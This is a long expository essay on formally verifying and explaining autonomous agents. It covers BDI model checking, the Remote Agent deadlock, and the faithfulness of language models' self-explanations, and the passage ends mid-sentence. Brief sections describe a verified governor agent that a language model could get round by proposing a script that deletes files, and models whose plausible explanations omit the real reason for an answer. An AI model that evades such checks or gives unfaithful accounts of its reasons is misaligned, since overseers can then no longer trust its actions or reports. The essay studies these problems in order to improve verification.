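The Greek letter φ (phi) stands for anything the agent might try to achieve, and "bad" stands for a bad state. The formula means that if the agent believes achieving φ will eventually lead to a bad state, it never intends to achieve φ.

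Let φ be "the robot is in the north corridor" and let bad be "the robot has fallen down the stairs". A robot that believes being in the north corridor leads to a fall must never intend to be there. Because bad appears only inside the belief, a robot that falls down stairs it didn't know about does not violate the requirement.

Taken literally, the formula forbids the intention even after the belief has changed. If builders fence off the stairs and the robot learns of this, □ still rules out the north corridor permanently. A verifier who wants the ban to last only as long as the belief could instead write □(B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ).

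AJPF cannot check the central formula as it stands, because its language allows B and I to apply only to single facts, such as "safe", and not to a whole "if... then" statement. What verifiers check in practice are more specific requirements with the same purpose. For the cruise control agent, Dennis and colleagues proved

□(A accelerate ⇒ B safe)

which means that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front.

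They describe the general approach as replacing □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B¬bad, which they paraphrase as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Strictly, that paraphrase is □¬B bad, which is easier to satisfy. A robot without a camera satisfies □¬B bad because it never believes that it is about to hit someone. To satisfy □B¬bad, it would have to believe at every moment that it is not about to hit anyone.

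### The search robot

The search robot may leave only if it has found someone or there is nobody to find. The corresponding requirement on its beliefs is

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

AJPF proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty. The proof covers an environment in which the robot may or may not detect a survivor at any point. The robot could still leave someone behind, because its sensors might miss a person under the rubble. Fisher and colleagues do not count this as an error in the agent, which made the best decision it could with the information it had.

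To show that the robot will actually find a survivor, Dennis and colleagues add assumptions about the world. They assume that the robot believes it sees a human exactly when it is in the same square as one, that it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and that the human stays still. The argument then runs as follows:

1. AJPF has proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually have believed itself to be in each square of the grid.
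2. Suppose that a survivor is in the corner square and that the robot never believes it sees her.
3. By step 1, the robot at some moment believes it is in the corner square.
4. Its beliefs about its position are correct, so it is in the corner square.
5. Its sensors are correct, so it believes it sees her. This contradicts step 2.

The robot must therefore see her at some point, and since its sensors are correct, it is then in her square. The proof fails without the assumption that she stays still, because she could crawl from an unsearched square into one that the robot has already searched. (Dennis and colleagues checked this for a grid of nine squares. AJPF's language has no way to say "every square", so they had to list them.)

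A second robot lifts rubble off the survivor. Nobody can prove that it will free her, because it may never manage to clear the rubble. But Dennis and colleagues proved that if it believes there is a human at some position, then eventually it intends to free her or believes that she is free:

B human ⇒ ◇(I free ∨ B free)

This is a requirement about what the robot tries to do, and it holds even if the rubble is too heavy.

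### The satellite that tried to go to two places

A satellite has to stay on a particular path. Nobody can guarantee that it will, since gas venting from a broken fuel line can push it off. Fisher and colleagues instead proved

□(B¬on_path ⇒ ◇I on_path)

Whenever the satellite believes it is not on its path, it will eventually intend to return.

They also tried and failed to prove that, under suitable conditions, the satellite would always eventually reach its path. If a message asked the satellite to move to a different position while it was correcting its course, its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to go to two places at once.

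Asking the satellite about its actions might not have revealed this. If asked why it was heading for its old path, it could have replied that it had drifted off course. If asked why it was heading for the new position, it could have replied that a message had told it to go there. Both replies would have been true, and both reasons acceptable. The fault was that the satellite acted on both reasons at once, and a verifier would have had to suspect this to ask about it.

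Testing had missed errors in this kind of software too. Dennis and colleagues had tested their satellite agent in simulation, where a program they called a "gremlin" caused hardware failures, and in a physical test facility, where people could push the model satellites off course. Model checking then led them to add several plans for situations in which information changed rapidly. In one such situation, the satellite had repaired a thruster and then received a report that it was broken again.

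### Three Rules of the Air

Unmanned aircraft have to follow rules written for human pilots. Fisher and his co-authors translated three of Britain's Rules of the Air into formulas and proved that an agent they wrote for such an aircraft satisfied them. A simulated environment supplied alerts about other aircraft, the flight path and air traffic control.

| Rule, in brief | Formula | How to read the formula |
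|---|---|---|
| When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each turns right | □(B approaching ⇒ B direction_right) | Whenever the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it believes its direction is to the right |
| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | □((B changing_heading ∧ B near_aerodrome ∧ ¬B told_otherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction_right) | Whenever the agent believes it is turning near an aerodrome, and does not believe it has been told otherwise, it does not believe its direction is to the right |
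| Do not taxi without permission | □(B taxiing ⇒ B clearance_given) | Whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance |

All three formulas concern only beliefs, so an agent that mishears a radio message and wrongly believes it has clearance can taxi without violating the third.

The translation can also expose problems in the rules. Suppose the aircraft is turning near an aerodrome, nobody has told it to turn right, and another aircraft approaches head-on. The first formula requires the agent to believe that its direction is to the right, and the second forbids this, so no agent can satisfy both. If Fisher and his co-authors ran both checks on the same set of runs, this situation cannot have come up in them. A human pilot would presumably avoid the collision and break the rule about left turns. Somebody has to decide that avoiding collisions takes priority and change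 the second formula to allow for it, which is a matter of validation. Fisher and his co-authors mention that verification can highlight inconsistencies in the rules, but they describe none in the article.

### What the proofs assume

These proofs cover only what the agent chooses, given its beliefs. Other methods have to check the beliefs and the control system, and the results then have to fit together.

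The cruise control agent is an example. Loos and colleagues had proved that cars do not collide if they accelerate only when a formula for the safe distance holds. The formula uses the cars' positions and speeds and how hard they can brake. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only when it believes doing so is safe. If the car calculates the safe distance correctly and passes the result to the agent, the two proofs imply that the agent's decisions to accelerate will not cause a collision, but neither proof covers a faulty distance sensor.

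Verifiers can also check some assumptions while the system is running. Dennis compares two AJPF checks of a cruise control agent. The first explored every combination of perceptions, covering 4,906 states in 32 minutes. The second assumed that the driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time and accelerates only when it is safe. It covered 1,677 states in about 8 minutes, but its result applies only while those assumptions hold.

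A run-time monitor can watch for events that violate the assumptions behind a proof. To test this, the researchers removed the part of the agent that stopped the driver from accelerating when it was unsafe. The modified agent passed the check only with the assumptions. They then ran it in a motorway simulation in which the driver could accelerate at any time, and the monitor raised a warning when the driver violated the assumption. The warning means that the proof no longer applies. People still have to decide what the car should do next, such as return control to the driver.

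### Explaining a counterexample

When a check fails, the engineer has a run that violates the requirement, but may not see why, because the run can be long and the requirement complicated. *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool that puts red dots on the run to mark the events responsible for the violation.

They needed a definition of a cause. A simple definition, that an event caused the failure if the failure would not have happened without it, gives the wrong answer when there is a backup. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so by the simple definition Suzy's throw was not a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition allows us to change other facts before applying the test. If Billy had not thrown,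 the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

The same problem arises in counterexamples. Suppose a parked robot must always have its brake on, its motor off and its lid closed, and at the first moment of a run all three are wrong. Putting the brake on would not be enough to satisfy the requirement. But it would be enough if the motor were already off and the lid closed, so the brake counts as a cause. The motor and lid are causes for the same reason, and the tool would mark all three.

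Finding the exact causes is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Beer and colleagues therefore use an approximate method whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the run and the size of the requirement. They report that its results matched users' intuitions in all their examples. The method needs only the run and the requirement, so it works with any model checker. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) deals with causes in infinite runs, which matter for requirements that something eventually happens. For instance, if a satellite never returns to its path, the run has no single moment at which it fails.

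Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, distinguish two kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the run that guarantees the violation, whatever the other facts are. A minimal repair is a set of facts that one could change to satisfy the requirement, where changing only some of them would not be enough.

In their example, a delivery agent must eventually serve every request, and must charge at the next moment whenever its battery is low. A run has two moments. There is a request at each, and the battery is low at the second. The agent neither delivers nor charges. Their definitions give three explanations of each kind:

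| Sufficient reasons for the violation | Minimal repairs |
|---|---|
| The battery is low at moment 2 | Battery not low at 2; delivery at 2 |
| There is a request at 2 and no delivery at 2 | Battery not low at 2; delivery at 1; no request at 2 |
| There is a request at 1 and no delivery at 1 or 2 | Battery not low at 2; no request at 1 or 2 |

Every repair overlaps with every reason, because a repair that left any reason intact would leave the violation in place. The rows therefore do not pair each reason with its own repair. An engineer told only about the battery might fix it and still have an agent that ignores requests.

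The low battery counts as a violation here because the run ends before the agent could charge. If the run comes from a log that someone cut off too early, the agent may have done nothing wrong. Before changing the program, the engineer should find out why the log ended where it did.

These methods locate the failure in the run but do not identify the faulty plan in the agent's program. Because the agent had reasons for its actions in the counterexample, the engineer can ask why it took them. For the satellite, the marked events might include the moment it set off for a second destination. Asking why it did so would lead to the plan that the message triggered, and the engineer could see that this plan does not cancel the earlier goal.

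### Questions from an inspector

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that supports both proofs and questions. Its example is a rover that measures radiation in a store of nuclear waste and must keep a certain distance from the drums. AJPF can check the agent's program before anyone uses it, and the operator can later ask why the rover went to one waypoint instead of another.

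An inspector can also ask about something the rover has not tried, such as "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The agent then does a dry run, in which it considers the instruction without carrying it out, finds that no plan allows it, and replies that its map shows the waypoint too close to a drum. This conveniently tests a safety rule, but it covers only one waypoint and the agent's beliefs at that moment. A proof can cover every combination of beliefs that the verifier included, but the inspector has to trust that the formula expresses the right rule. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating the formulas into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can check this. The paper describes a design that they had not yet built.

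### Large agents

Model checking becomes slow as agents grow. Dennis and colleagues give these figures for their satellite agent, on a laptop and for slightly different requirements:

| Thruster failures that the check allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One thruster | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| Any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

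The requirement in the second row is that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position if repairs and planning succeed. When Dennis and colleagues tried to extend the check to all three thrusters, it became too large to finish in a reasonable time. They describe the speed of their tools as the most urgent problem. Each additional yes-or-no perception doubles the number of combinations, so a faster computer would allow only a few more perceptions.

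Fisher told Muehlhauser that verifying very large agents is probably infeasible, which is why he wants to keep the agent small and leave planning to other modules. This makes the proof easier but reduces what it covers, so the choice of which decisions to leave to other modules affects safety. For example, if a planning module gives the agent three routes that all pass the stairs, a proof that the agent always picks the safest of them is of little use.

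Dividing the work between several proofs also helps. In the rescue example, Dennis and colleagues checked the searching robot and the lifting robot separately, then combined the results with the assumption that messages between them arrive, so AJPF never had to explore every combination of the two robots' states. For vehicle convoys, Dennis describes using AJPF to check the agents' decisions and another model checker to check timing, which AJPF's language cannot express.

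### Systems without a decision layer

A more basic objection is that many systems have no separate agent to check. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no plans for AJPF to run and no stored beliefs for B to refer to.

One response is to add such an agent. Fisher told Muehlhauser that some robotics researchers were adding a "governor", which assesses the safety or ethics of each proposed action before the robot takes it. The governor makes high-level decisions about what to allow, so it can be the agent that someone verifies. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) used AJPF to explore how to build such a component.

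The same arrangement could work with a language model. Suppose a model manages someone's files and can propose actions, but a small agent has to approve them. The agent approves a deletion only if it believes that the user has confirmed it. A verifier could then prove

□(A delete ⇒ B confirmed)

for every sequence of proposals, without knowing anything about how the model works. This is a much smaller task than verifying the model, because the checker can treat its proposals as random inputs.

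The proof would have two important gaps. First, something has to decide whether the user's message counts as confirmation. If another language model does this, the agent's belief is only as reliable as that model. Second, the agent has to recognise a deletion. If the model proposes running a script that deletes the files, the agent may approve it as an ordinary program.

The approving agent could truthfully answer "Why did you allow this deletion?" by citing the user's confirmation, but it could not explain why the model proposed the deletion. Finding that out requires asking the model or examining its internal workings.

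## What beliefs and goals cannot explain

Even if an agent's answer is true and includes every belief, goal and preference behind its action, it may leave much of what happened unexplained. Newell expected this, and called the knowledge level radically incomplete. A full description of a program, together with its starting state and inputs, determines what the program will do, but a full description of an agent's knowledge and goals often fails to predict its behaviour. He thought whole ranges of behaviour could be described only at the symbol level.

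There are several kinds of gap, and evidence that fills one of them may be useless for another.

### Ties

Suppose the delivery robot's battery is low, and there are two identical chargers, one 10 metres to its left and the other 10 metres to its right. It goes left. Either charger would serve its goal, so the candidates are {left, right}, and Newell's principle implies only that the robot will do one or the other. A general goal such as saving effort often narrows the candidates to one, but it cannot do so here because the chargers are equally far away.

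If someone asks why the robot went to the left charger rather than the right one, the true answer is that it had no preference, but something in the program still made it go left. The program may have taken the first charger on a list, drawn a random number, or stored one distance as 9.99 metres because of a rounding error. A verifier can find out by reading the selection routine, or by swapping the two chargers on the list and running the program again.

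If both chargers are acceptable, she may not need to know. But how a program breaks ties can matter when the same tie keeps coming up. Suppose rooms 11 and 12 often request deliveries at the same time, and the robot always serves the lower number first. It has no preference for room 11, but the people in room 12 always wait longer, and they might reasonably ask for a different rule.

Newell's own example is harder. In Frank Stockton's short story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a king punishes his daughter's lover by making him choose between two identical doors. One door leads to a tiger that will kill him, and the other leads to a lady he will have to marry. The princess finds out which door is which and that the lady is her chief rival in beauty. She signals a door to her lover, and he opens it. The story ends without revealing what was behind it.

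The princess is not indifferent between the doors, but each defeats one of her goals. She wants her lover to live, and she does not want to lose him to her rival. Newell claims that we could not determine which door she chose even from a model containing everything she knew. She did choose, but that does not mean anyone could describe at the knowledge level how she did so.

Adding a preference to the model would settle the princess's choice but would not necessarily explain it. Newell accepts that a theory can give an agent a complete set of preferences that settles every choice. He objects that such a theory "abandons the enterprise", because the preferences then dictate the actions directly and knowledge no longer connects actions to goals. If our only evidence that the princess preferred the lady is that she signalled the lady's door, citing this preference merely repeats what she did.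 The preference would explain more if she had told a friend about it the night before, or if it also predicted her later choices. The same test applies to a preference that a program infers from an agent's choice between available branches.

### Why Remote Agent stopped

The Remote Agent software froze while flying NASA's Deep Space One probe, although its goals and plan were sound. Engineers gave it goals, such as running the probe's ion engine for at most 12 hours, instead of a timed list of commands. A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks, an executive broke the tasks down into commands, and a diagnosis module inferred the spacecraft's state from its sensors.

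According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999), engineers received confirmation that the experiment had begun at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. At about seven the next morning, they realised that Remote Agent had not sent the expected command for the engine to stop thrusting. The spacecraft was healthy, but Remote Agent's executive was no longer carrying out the plan.

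By the principle of rationality, an agent with this goal and plan would have stopped the engine, but Remote Agent did not. An observer who insisted on finding a reason might wrongly conclude that it had come to value thrust more highly.

The cause was an error in how two threads, sequences of instructions that run at the same time, waited for each other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty code. Call the threads A and B. A counter goes up by one whenever B signals an event, and A remembers the value it last saw. Suppose that value is 4:

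1. A compares the counter with its remembered value. Both are 4, so there has been no new event, and A decides to wait for one.
2. Before A starts waiting, B signals an event and the counter goes up to 5. A signal only wakes threads that are already waiting, so this one has no effect.
3. A starts waiting for an event that has already happened.
4. B waits for an event from A before it continues. A cannot signal one while it is waiting, so neither thread ever continues.

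The fix is to put steps 1 and 3 in a critical section, a piece of code that other threads cannot interrupt. B could then signal only before A checks the counter or after A has started waiting, and A would detect the event either way.

### What the tests and checks had covered

More than 590 tests did not reveal this error. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists 269 tests of the planner, more than 300 tests on low-fidelity simulators and 22 on more realistic equipment. The team repeated most of these tests for each of six software releases. The 22 realistic tests took place after the probe's launch in October 1998 but before the experiment.

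The two threads had also run through this piece of code thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. However, a tester does not control the order in which threads take their steps. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

different orders, and perhaps only a few of them cause a failure. Havelund and colleagues add that the order is highly sensitive to the operating environment, including what else the computer is running. An order that almost never occurs on the ground may therefore be more common in flight.

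A model checker tries all the orders. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues used one called SPIN on part of the executive. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and each check took no more than 20 seconds. They found five errors. The abstract describes all five as concurrency errors, but the body of the paper describes one as a harmless inefficiency in which code ran twice instead of once.

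One of the other four had the same pattern as the later deadlock. A process was supposed to wake up whenever a condition that some task relied on stopped holding, for example if a camera that should have been on was off. The process missed any change that happened after it checked for changes but before it went to sleep. Havelund and colleagues suggested a critical section to prevent this. But programmers wrote the code that failed in flight after the 1997 check had ended, and nobody repeated the check on the new code.

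After the freeze, the Remote Agent team challenged Havelund's group to find the error. The group knew only that it involved communication between the planner and the executive. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines on Friday afternoon, and others built a small model of them. To keep the number of states finite, they had the counter go from 2 back to 0 instead of rising forever. By Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock. Some of the group had already suspected the right lines because they remembered the error from 1997.

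The lesson Bernard and colleagues draw closely fits Newell's distinction. Their tests had concentrated on Remote Agent's models of the spacecraft, which contained its knowledge. The general-purpose programs that used this knowledge were tested mainly as a side effect. The researchers concluded that checking the models is not enough, and recommended using formal methods to check the programs.

There is some evidence that Remote Agent helped diagnose its own bug. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, an announcement from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, quotes the computer scientist Nicola Muscettola crediting Remote Agent with "providing a list of possible reasons for the bug". The technical accounts describe engineers using low-level commands to get more information from the executive. A correct entry on that list would have described a timing error between two parts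 of the program, not anything Remote Agent believed or wanted.

Treating each thread as a small agent gives a knowledge-level explanation of the deadlock. Thread A waited because it believed that B had not signalled, and B waited because it believed the same of A. This would help an engineer see which threads to look at, but it does not explain the error. A's belief was true when it checked the counter, and the error occurred between checking and waiting. A description in terms of beliefs and goals cannot represent how long a program takes to act on what it has found out.

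### Mechanisms and reasons

The four steps above explain the halt by its mechanism, meaning the parts of the system and how they interact. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe how biologists arrive at such explanations and argue that AI researchers should work the same way. Biologists break a system's behaviour down into simpler functions, find the part that performs each function, and put the parts back together to see how they produce the whole. In Remote Agent's case, responding to events breaks down into checking for an event, waiting for one and signalling. Each corresponds to a line or two of code, and we can see the error when we consider the lines together.

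Explanations by reasons and explanations by mechanism help us predict different things. The errors of 1997 and 1999 had little in common at the knowledge level, since one concerned a process that watched for broken conditions and the other a thread that carried out plans. But their mechanism was the same, so anyone who understood the first error knew what to look for elsewhere in the code. Conversely, the delivery robot's two programs have different mechanisms, since one puts a penalty on stairs and the other rules them out, but the same reason lets us predict that both will take the 50-metre south corridor.

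Kästner and Crook hold that explaining single outputs does not reveal how a system works as a whole, and that people can predict what it will do in new situations only if they know this. They admit that acquiring this knowledge may take much more time and labour. A verifier would still need to know the system's goals. The account of threads A and B explains why the engine kept running, but a verifier can call this a failure only if they know that the plan was to stop it.

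### False beliefs

Remote Agent ran again on the Friday, in a six-hour experiment to meet the objectives it had missed. This time the problem was in its beliefs. When it was time to start the ion engine, a message about the engine's state got lost between the probe's ordinary flight software and Remote Agent. Without confirmation that the engine had changed state, Remote Agent stopped sending the commands to start it, which Nayak and colleagues call the correct response. Its belief about the engine no longer matched the engine's actual state, but the mismatch was harmless, and Remote Agent met its remaining objectives.

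If an engineer had asked why Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence, a true answer would have been that it had no confirmation of the engine's new state. That answer explains the action completely, but it doesn't explain why the confirmation was missing. Remote Agent had no information about that, because the message disappeared before reaching it. To find out, someone would have to compare the messages the flight software sent with those that arrived. Bernard and colleagues write that nobody had determined the cause.

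In other cases, the system receives the information but misinterprets it. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Suppose a robot that uses such a model puts the apple in a drawer for electronics. If asked why, it could truthfully answer that it believed the apple was a phone. It might even add that the label had influenced this belief, which a program that highlights the important parts of an image would also show.

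Neither answer explains why a label should count for more than the apple it is stuck to. The researchers looked inside the model and found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to explain and others like it easy to predict. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to foresee the mistake.

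### Where beliefs and preferences come from

Whoever set the delivery robot's 40-metre penalty for passing the stairs may have worked it out from accident records, or may have tried a few values and kept the first one that looked sensible. The robot would give the same answer in both cases, but a verifier should trust the number more in the first. The rules in medical expert systems also left out the reasons for following them.

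A stranger example comes from the two-day experiment on Deep Space One, in which Remote Agent had to leave a camera on throughout. If asked why, it could have answered truthfully that it believed the camera's switch was stuck. The switch worked, but the engineers were simulating a fault. They had planned to do this for only part of an earlier, six-day version of the test. Then the mission's managers, who were worried about the camera's temperature, asked them not to turn it off. The engineers extended the simulated fault to the whole two-day test, which guaranteed that Remote Agent would leave the camera on. Its answer would have reported its belief accurately, but would have left out the concern about temperature that led the engineers to give it that belief, because it knew nothing about that concern.

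The Uber car that killed a pedestrian did not have emergency braking enabled. According to a footnote in Dazeley and colleagues, this was to prevent the "potential for erratic vehicle behavior". So people had weighed sudden, unnecessary braking against the danger of not braking at all. A car with a good explanation program might report that emergency braking was unavailable, but an investigator who wanted to know whether their decision was reasonable would need to consult the company's records and the people involved.

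Training can give an AI system a preference that no programmer chose. For example, the game-playing agent that collected too many shields could truthfully answer that it preferred them to apples, but researchers had to compare it with agents trained on longer episodes to trace that preference to its short training episodes.

### Options that never came up

In its answer, a system can compare only the options it considered. It may have missed an option because nobody represented it in the program, as when the robot has no action for waiting. It may also have run out of time before finding an option that it could represent.

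The second problem affected Remote Agent's planner. In early 1999 the team found situations where the planner worked correctly but did not produce a plan within its time limit. It kept trying and abandoning the same kinds of partial plan. Earlier tests had assumed that the probe would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took more than an hour. One failure depended on three quantities together: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next navigation pictures were due, and how long the probe needed to turn towards the first asteroid. The tests covered every pair of values but not every combination of three, so they could not reliably detect this failure.

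The team could not test every moment at which the probe might need a new plan, because each of the 172,800 seconds in two days could be the start of a different problem. They identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at and around them. They concluded that the planner would fail for about 0.5 per cent of start times, or roughly 860 of the 172,800.

Suppose the planner fails at one of these times and someone asks why Remote Agent did not take a picture of an asteroid. It could truthfully answer that it had no plan for doing so, but the person could not tell from this whether a plan was impossible or the search was too slow. Newell's theory makes the difference especially hard to express, because he holds that an agent with logical statements knows everything that follows from them. If Remote Agent's model implied that a certain plan would work, then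 at the knowledge level it already knew of that plan. Newell accepts that this is a poor approximation in many cases, such as when a person has had only a short time to study new axioms.

A record of the search would fill this gap. The team had a tool that graphed how complete the planner's current plan was after each step. If the line stayed flat for a long time, the planner was probably repeating work without making progress. On the first day of the experiment, the graph showed the planner backtracking much more than it had in rehearsal, although it did find a plan. The team traced this to a file of asteroids to photograph, which differed between the probe and the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

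### Would a richer vocabulary help?

One could reply that these gaps exist only because the answers contain too little. Dazeley and colleagues want explanations to cover an agent's motivations, what it thinks others intend, how it interprets cultural expectations, and how it generated the explanation itself. They also want systems to be able to report ordinary faults, such as an incorrect setting. A system might add how confident it was in each belief, where the belief came from, and why its designers gave it each preference.

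Other kinds of information would fill some of these gaps. A robot that keeps a record of its choices can report that it had no preference between the chargers and took the first on its list. A planner can report that it stopped because it ran out of time. A design rationale can record who chose the 40-metre penalty and on what evidence, as long as somebody wrote this down and kept it up to date, but it cannot do so for a preference that nobody chose. A description of the training might suggest where such a preference came from, but an experiment would have to confirm it.

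Reporting confidence helps with false beliefs only when the system has some sign that it may be wrong. A robot with a dazzled camera might report that it was only 55 per cent sure the crossing was empty, and an engineer would know to check the camera. Remote Agent received no such sign when its message disappeared. If the flight software had repeated its readings at regular intervals, Remote Agent could have detected that its information about the engine was getting old. Bernard and colleagues write that repeating the readings would have prevented the problem, but that they considered it outside the scope of the experiment. Even then, Remote Agent could have reported that a reading was missing but not what had happened to it.

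A richer vocabulary helps least with options that the program cannot represent and with faults below the knowledge level. If a robot's program cannot describe an option, that option will not appear in any record of what the robot compared, so a person has to suggest it. When a fault stopped Remote Agent's executive, a separate monitor could have reported that it had stopped, but the engineers could already see that. To report the cause, the monitor would have had to describe threads, counters and the order of their steps.

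At that point the answer is no longer at the knowledge level. Newell defines knowledge in terms of the agent's surroundings and treats statements about its internal processing separately. A verifier has no reason to refuse such statements if they are true. But knowledge-level answers were attractive because a person could understand and check them without knowing how the program works. For example, an electrician who can correct a rule about a light switch can do little with a report about a missing critical section.

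| Question | Can a knowledge-level answer supply it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the robot use the left charger rather than the identical one on the right? | Only that it had no preference | The selection routine, or another run with the list reordered |
| Why did Remote Agent not stop the engine? | No | The code, and a check of the orders in which its threads can run |
| Why did it stop trying to start the engine on the Friday? | Yes: it had no confirmation of the engine's new state | Nothing further for the action itself |
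| Why was the confirmation missing? | No | Records of the messages sent and received |
| Why did the robot take the apple for a phone? | Partly, if it can cite the label | An examination of how the model processes pictures and words |
| Why does passing the stairs count as 40 metres? | Only if someone recorded a rationale | Design records and the evidence behind the number |
| Why did the trained agent prefer shields? | No | Details of its training, and a comparison with agents trained differently |
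| Why did the planner not offer another plan? | Only if it considered that plan or recorded why its search ended | The search record, and a longer search |
| Why did the robot not wait at the junction? | Only that waiting was not among its options | A person who compares its list of actions with what it could physically do |

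## Whether a language model's stated reasons are the ones that moved it

A BDI agent can explain an action by reading off the plans, beliefs and goals that produced it. A language model has no such list to read. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the text before it, and it writes its explanations the same way. Suppose it deletes a folder and, when someone asks why, replies that the folder was empty. This is a sensible reason and may be the true one, but a model that had deleted the folder because of its name could have written the same reply.

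An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the action, and plausible if people find it convincing. The computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew this distinction in 2020, and later work on language models relies on it. The explanation "The folder was empty" is plausible whether or not it is faithful. "The folder's name began with a z" might be faithful, although few people would accept it as a reason.

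### Explanations modelled on human ones

Some researchers have aimed for explanations that sound human. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a system that Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl built for a neural network that plays Frogger, a video game about a frog crossing a busy road. They collected many examples of people saying aloud what they were doing as they played, then adapted a language-translation network to translate moves in the game into English. When the frog moves left, the system might produce "I'm moving left to stay behind the blue truck."

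This sentence gives a reason a person might have had for the move. Nothing in the method, as the article describes it, connects the sentence to how the playing network chose the move. If that network had learned to move left whenever one corner of the screen was dark, the translator could still mention the truck.

Such sentences can help spectators. Riedl recalled a Go match between a DeepMind program and the champion Lee Sedol, in which commentators described what the program was seeing and thinking. He said that the program did not work that way, but that the commentary was essential to understanding the match. It would be less useful to a verifier trying to predict the program's next move.

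People's own explanations are not always faithful either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using common ideas about what causes such choices, much as an onlooker would. A program that learns to explain itself by imitating people may therefore learn to explain its own choices this way.

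Even experts cannot be relied on to notice a faulty explanation. MIT Technology Review also reports a study in which eleven AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular tools that chart what a model has learned to rely on. They tended to misread the charts and trust them too much, even when the researchers had manipulated the output so that it made no sense. A survey of about 200 other professionals found similar confusion. The study tested charts, but readers are probably no more likely to doubt a fluent written explanation, which is easier to read.

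### Reasoning before an action and accounts after it

Many language models write a chain of thought, working through a problem before they answer or act. Each token depends on the text before it, so this reasoning can influence the action. An explanation requested after the action cannot have influenced it, and is at best an accurate report of why the model acted.

Researchers can test a chain of thought by altering it and seeing whether the action changes. To test an explanation the model gives after acting, they have to change something in the original situation and see whether the action and the explanation both change.

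A chain of thought can influence the action and still be misleading. Suppose a student asks a question and adds that her teacher thinks the answer is C. The model writes a paragraph of arguments for C and then answers C. Deleting the paragraph might change the answer, which would show that the arguments affected it. But if the model would have argued for B without the remark about the teacher, the remark was also a reason for the answer, and the paragraph leaves it out.

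*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that prompting a model to explain its predictions may change them, since researchers have observed effects on accuracy. If people will use the model without explanations, a verifier who tests it with them may be testing a different system.

### Changing one factor

The usual test of an explanation has four steps:

1. Give the model a question and record its answer.
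2. Make one change to the question, such as adding a word.
3. Ask again. If the answer is different and everything else was the same, the change influenced it.
4. Check whether the model's explanation of its new answer mentions what changed.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The model has to decide whether Jordan did this to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose it answers "to be helpful" and explains that staying late is generous. The researchers then change the sentence to say Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the model answers "to take credit".

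A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the word, for example by saying that secrecy suggests Jordan had something to hide. If the model instead says that office workers often compete for recognition, the explanation is plausible, but it applies equally well to the original sentence, for which the model gave the other answer. It therefore cannot explain why the answer changed.

There are four possible results:

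| | The explanation mentions the word | The explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | Faithful | Omits an operative reason |
| The word did not change the answer | Cites something that made no difference | Faithful |

Some experiments count only the cases in the top row. A model could get a perfect score in those by mentioning every word in the question. Cheah and colleagues use a measure that covers all four results, the correlation between influence and mention. If a and b are the numbers of cases in the top row, from left to right, and c and d are those in the bottom row, the correlation is

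φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

It is 1 if the model mentions the word exactly when the word changed its answer, and 0 if mentions have nothing to do with influence. For example, suppose the added word changed the answer in 50 cases and made no difference in another 50. A model that mentions it in 40 of the first 50 and 10 of the others scores

φ = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6

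A model that mentions it in 40 of 50 cases either way scores 0, but would score 80 per cent on a test that counted only the top row.

Even a score of 0.6 can overstate how much a verifier should believe an explanation. The example has equal numbers of influential and uninfluential words, as the researchers' data do, but most words in an ordinary question probably make no difference to the answer. If only one word in 20 does, and the model mentions words at the same rates as before, the probability that a word it mentions was influential is

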